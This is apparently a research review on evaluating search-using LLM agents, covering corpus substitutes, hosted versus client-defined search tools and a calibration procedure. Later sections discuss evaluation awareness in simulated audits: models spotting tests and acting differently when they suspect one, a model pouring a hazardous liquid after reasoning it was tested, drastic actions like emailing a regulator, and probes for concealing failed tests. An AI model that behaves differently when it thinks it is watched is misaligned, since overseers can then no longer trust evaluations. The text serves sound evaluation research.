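Researchers also have to choose how to search a corpus. BM25, a traditional method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. An embedding model represents texts as lists of numbers and finds documents with a similar meaning. In BrowseComp-Plus, both methods return five results, and the agent reads the first 512 tokens of each. The table shows how accurately five models answered with each method:

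| Model | BM25 | Embedding model (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second when the models search with BM25 but last when they search the same documents with the embedding model. These are 2025 models, but the search method could also change the ranking in a newer comparison. Accuracy can also depend on how much of each document the agent can read. GPT-4.1's accuracy with the embedding model rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents.

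Chen and colleagues also tested whether 100,000 documents are enough by adding web pages until the corpus had 9.8 million. They concluded that the search methods ranked the same on the larger corpus. But for Qwen3-32B, the embedding model's lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 percentage points to 1.7. The test also covered only two models, neither of which got much more than 10% of the questions right. *CORE* (2026) uses a more demanding version of the test, moving the BrowseComp-Plus questions to a collection of 553 million documents built independently of the benchmark.

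### DR³-Eval's sandbox and the live web

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR³-Eval*, compared a fixed corpus with live search directly. Their benchmark has 100 report-writing tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. In each task, the agent receives a user's files and a separate small corpus, which the researchers call a sandbox. It mixes useful pages with misleading and irrelevant ones. On a subset of the English tasks, the researchers ran two models with the sandbox and again with live web search. All scores are out of 100:

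| Measure | Qwen3-235B, sandbox | Qwen3-235B, live | Gemini 2.5 Pro, sandbox | Gemini 2.5 Pro, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key findings from the corpus | 33.2 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 |
| Key findings from the user's files | 23.9 | 20.2 | 27.4 | 25.4 |
| Required sources cited | 36.3 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| Factual accuracy | 59.0 | 60.3 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Instructions followed | 73.6 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 84.1 |
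| Depth of analysis | 63.8 | 62.0 | 67.8 | 70.4 |
| Average | 48.3 | 48.0 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

Xie and colleagues see no obvious systematic bias and call the sandbox a reliable substitute for web search. They argue that overall scores are close and citation scores are especially consistent, which suggests that the agents relied on largely the same core pages in both settings.

The citation argument fits Gemini but not Qwen, whose citation score fell by 8.3 points, the largest change in the table. Qwen's six scores changed by 4.3 points on average, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Four of the six measures moved in the same direction for both models. That may be chance, but a systematic difference between the sandbox and the web could also cause it. Qwen's citation score could have fallen even if its sources were just as good, because the measure counts only sources chosen in advance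 and Qwen may have cited other pages on the live web.

The comparison covers at most 50 tasks, and the table has no uncertainty intervals. The comparison is reasonable evidence that the sandbox preserves these two models' overall scores on this kind of task. Gemini's lead was similar in both settings (8.8 and 9.8 points). The results provide only weak evidence about the Chinese tasks, other models or behaviour the benchmark doesn't score, such as how often an agent searches. They also concern live search in general, which may differ from a particular provider's hosted tool.

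A similar comparison in Zhu, Li and colleagues' *UniACE* (2026) had a very different result. The researchers ran agents on the live web and on saved copies of the benchmarks' official reference pages:

| Task and model | Live web | Saved pages |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, Qwen3-30B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| Research, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| Research, GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

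On the live web, some pages had disappeared, some sites returned empty or garbled text to programs, and advertisements and menus used up the agents' token budget. The researchers warn that the gap reflects more than the web's instability, because the saved pages also gave the agents different documents in a different form. The saved pages would also have given a misleading comparison of models. On the research tasks, GPT-4o mini led Llama by 4 points on the live web and by 35 on the saved pages.

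The results probably differ partly because DR³-Eval deliberately includes bad pages. When Xie and colleagues removed the misleading ones in a test on 20 tasks, every model performed significantly better. A corpus that contains only good sources is probably too easy to stand in for the web.

### Where a substitute can differ

| Difference | Possible effect on the agent | What to check |
|---|---|---|
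| Ranking | It reads other pages, or stops searching sooner | The top addresses for the same queries |
| Freshness | It misses recent changes | Questions whose answers changed recently |
| Length and format of results | It opens more or fewer pages | Tokens per result, and which fields each result has |
| Tool name and description | It uses the tool more or less often | The share of tasks in which it calls the tool |
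| Training on the provider's tool | It writes worse queries or handles errors badly | Invalid calls, and what the agent does after an error |
| Filtering by code | It reads text that a program would have removed | The hosted tool with filtering on and off |

Search services aren't interchangeable just because they share an interface. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) sent 200 questions to Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo through the same tool. The services tied on many questions, but each was best on a substantial share of the rest, and the type of question didn't predict which service would do best.

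Researchers may not be able to give every model the same tool definition. Zhu and colleagues note in their paper on evaluation targets that OpenAI's strict mode requires a definition to mark every input as required, while Gemini accepts only some of the usual ways to describe inputs. A researcher comparing OpenAI and Gemini models may therefore have to write two definitions of one tool and check that they mean the same thing.

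The effect of training is the hardest to measure, because researchers can't retrain a commercial model without its provider's tool. The UniACE study shows how much the surrounding format can affect a model's score. On a set of retail customer service tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% in the benchmark's original software to 28.7% in UniACE's shared software, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. The prompts and other parts of the agent changed along with the tool format, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training, and both models are old.

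A substitute that returns plain text is closest to Anthropic's hosted search with dynamic filtering turned off. To imitate filtering, the researcher could let the model search the corpus with code. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) has agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents with terminal commands instead of a search index, so a model can write commands that pick out the lines it needs. Anthropic's tool still differs because a search engine first chooses the pages.

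### The same model on hosted and client-defined search

Few studies compare the same model on a provider's hosted search and on a client-defined one. The most direct comparison is *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026), from the delivery company DoorDash. The researchers tested five models with their providers' hosted search and with DoorDash's own gateway, which can send queries to different search services. These are the models' average accuracies on SimpleQA and on FreshQA, whose questions depend on recent information:

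| Search tool | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's hosted search | 87.7% | 72.6% |
| Gateway with BrightData | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| Gateway with Serper | 83.3% | 67.3% |
| Gateway with Tavily | 71.6% | 67.2% |

Serper and Tavily look interchangeable on FreshQA but are almost 12 points apart on SimpleQA. A substitute that passes a test on one kind of question may therefore fail on another. The difference also depends on the model. Replacing hosted search with BrightData lowered GPT-4o mini's FreshQA score by 1.8 points and GPT-4o's by 7.8.

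Hosted search sometimes also changed the form of the answer. The researchers told the models to give only the name or short phrase that answered the question, but in one set of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 with hosted search began 78.1% of its answers by explaining what the search had found. Its median answer was 353 characters long, compared with 13 through the gateway. A scoring program that required an exact match marked many of these answers wrong, although 62.3% of those marked wrong contained the correct answer. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that hosted search found worse information.

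DoorDash built the gateway and uses it, so the company has an interest in the result. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4, and models and hosted tools have changed since. The study covers only short questions, not long research tasks or tools that run code.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, tested a GPT-5.4 agent on 100 hard questions with each of three search services. They kept the prompt, the tool for opening pages and the other settings the same.

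| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions for which the search results alone supported the answer | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions for which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The total scores are nearly identical, but the agent answered only 10 questions correctly with all three services and 44 with at least one. Brave's results contained more text, and the agent opened fewer pages when using Brave. A researcher studying how carefully agents check their sources might reach different conclusions with Brave than with Firecrawl, despite the equal scores.

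Some of the disagreement is probably chance, because the agent might get different questions right even if it used the same service twice. Selvam and Ghosh used one run per question and service, so their data can't separate chance from differences between the services. They also ran the services one after another on the same morning, so changes over time could explain some of the disagreement.

### When another model invents the tool results

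A further problem with a simulated tool is that the agent may recognise that it is simulated. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, relies on simulation. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains that an auditor model writes the scenario for the model under test, called the target, including the user's messages, the tool definitions and the tool results. A judge model then scores the finished conversation.

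For example, a researcher might ask the auditor to test whether a coding agent conceals a failed software test. If the agent asks to open `test_results.txt`, the auditor makes up its contents. If the agent then lists the folder, the auditor must invent a listing that includes the file, with a believable size and date. The researcher can test almost any situation this way without building it, but each invented detail may reveal to the agent that the situation is simulated.

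*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models saw a Petri transcript next to a real one and were asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the Petri transcript about half the time. The researchers also tried a version in which the auditor wrote four drafts of each message or tool result, revised them with feedback from a copy of the target, and used the one the copy found most realistic.

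| Model | Chose standard Petri | Chose the revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

These models could nearly always identify the simulation when asked to look for it. They may be less suspicious during an ordinary task, so Ahlqvist and colleagues treat this test as something like an upper bound on awareness. A model's unprompted remarks give a lower bound, since it may notice a test and not mention it.

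Models can also often suspect a simulation without being prompted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), about a security incident at UK AISI, used Petri to simulate environments with internet access. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated. But every model except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that a service was real than that it was simulated.

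The same investigation distinguishes two suspicions that can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may take a harmful action because it expects no real damage, which would make the measured rate of harmful actions too high. The rate would be too low if the model behaved better than usual because it thought someone was testing its conduct.

Evidence is mixed on how models' behaviour changes when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made the model more careful, or the model may have suspected a test more often when a task was obviously dangerous. In one episode, it reasoned that it was in a simulated test and might be expected to refuse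 to pour a liquid, then poured it anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment that artificially changed models' awareness of tests. The effect on behaviour differed between models in size and direction.

Making the simulation more realistic also changes the measured behaviour. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' revised audits, scores for worrying behaviour rose for both Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. The scenarios had changed too, so these shifts may not be due to the models' awareness of being tested. GPT-5.5's original score came largely from drastic actions such as emailing a regulator, and the more realistic audits no longer created the situations that had led to them.

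### Starting a simulation from a real session

An auditor can continue a real session instead of inventing a whole one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut recorded coding sessions at a suitable point and had an auditor model write up to three more exchanges, including the tool results. A judge model then compared the transcripts with other real sessions. It preferred the continued sessions in 42% of comparisons, the same sessions without a simulated ending in 43%, and Petri scenarios written from scratch in 29%.

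The judge read the real part of each session along with the invented part, so the 42% doesn't show that the invented tool results were equally convincing by themselves. That figure also comes from only ten original sessions. However, only 5 of 900 continued sessions contained any sign that the agent suspected a test, compared with 1 of 100 real sessions. In one of the five, Kimi K3 noticed that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

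OpenAI used a related method with real user conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness in these simulations at no more than 2.6 times the rate in actual use, which was much closer to the actual rate than in traditional tests. Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, but Lim and Neo's sessions came from a public dataset.

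### A calibration procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to use a fixed corpus in place of hosted search to study how often agents warn users about conflicting sources. They can calibrate the substitute as follows:

1. Before any runs, choose the measures and the largest acceptable difference for each. For example, success rates and warning rates might have to agree within 5 percentage points, and the average number of searches within one. If the main study is looking for a 5-point effect, its tolerance should be smaller than that.

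2. Select tasks like those in the main study, including some with recent information if the study will need it. Don't reuse tasks that helped to tune the substitute.

3. Run every task with the hosted tool, with the substitute, and with the hosted tool again, in random order. The two hosted runs show how much the results vary without any substitution. This is important for sources, which can differ a lot even between two answers from the same app.

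4. Compare the runs task by task. Record whether the agent succeeded, how many calls it made, which addresses it used and whether it gave a warning. Read a sample of the answers to catch differences in format that could mislead the scoring program.

5. Accept the substitute for a given measure only if the whole uncertainty interval lies within the tolerance. A substitute may pass for success and fail for the number of searches, in which case it is suitable for studying the first but not the second.

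6. Repeat a smaller version of the test during the study, and whenever the model or the hosted tool changes.

The fifth step needs a calculation, because a small difference in average scores may only mean that the test was too small to find a larger one. If each task runs once with each tool, the tasks on which both tools succeed or both fail don't affect the difference:

```
difference     = (solved only with substitute − solved only with hosted tool) / tasks
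standard error ≈ √(solved only with substitute + solved only with hosted tool) / tasks
```

The second line is an approximation that works when the difference is small. DoorDash's researchers made such a comparison on 2,335 shopping queries, with Gemini Flash and its hosted Google search. The model was right only with the gateway on 76 queries and only with hosted search on 72:

```
difference     = (76 − 72) / 2,335   ≈ 0.2 percentage points
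standard error ≈ √(76 + 72) / 2,335  ≈ 0.5 percentage points
```

The 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.2 points, so the gateway would pass with a tolerance of 2 points but not 1.

Brave and Tavily scored equally in Selvam and Ghosh's comparison, but they would not pass the test even with a tolerance of 5 points, because the interval for their difference ran from −9 to 9 points. Pairs of the search services disagreed on about 23 of the 100 questions on average. At that rate, a researcher would need about 350 tasks for an interval of 5 points on each side and about 980 for 3 points. Passing the test usually takes more tasks, because the measured difference is rarely exactly zero.

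If the main study compares two models, the researcher should run both with both tools and check whether the gap between the models' scores is the same with each. A substitute that lowers both scores by 6 points preserves the gap, but one that helps only the weaker model changes it, even if it brings that model closer to its score on the live web.

Calibration is harder when the main study changes what the tool returns, because the researcher can't edit a hosted search result. An agent that behaves the same way with both tools on ordinary results might not do so on false ones. As a partial check, the researcher can put a page with false information on their own site and have the agent open it with the hosted fetch tool and with the substitute.

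To test a simulated tool, a researcher can compare its invented results with real ones on harmless tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) took tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them in its test environment. If a model is more suspicious there than in the original sessions, the environment is the likely cause, since the tasks are nearly the same. If it becomes suspicious only when a task involves something like sabotage, better tool results may not help.
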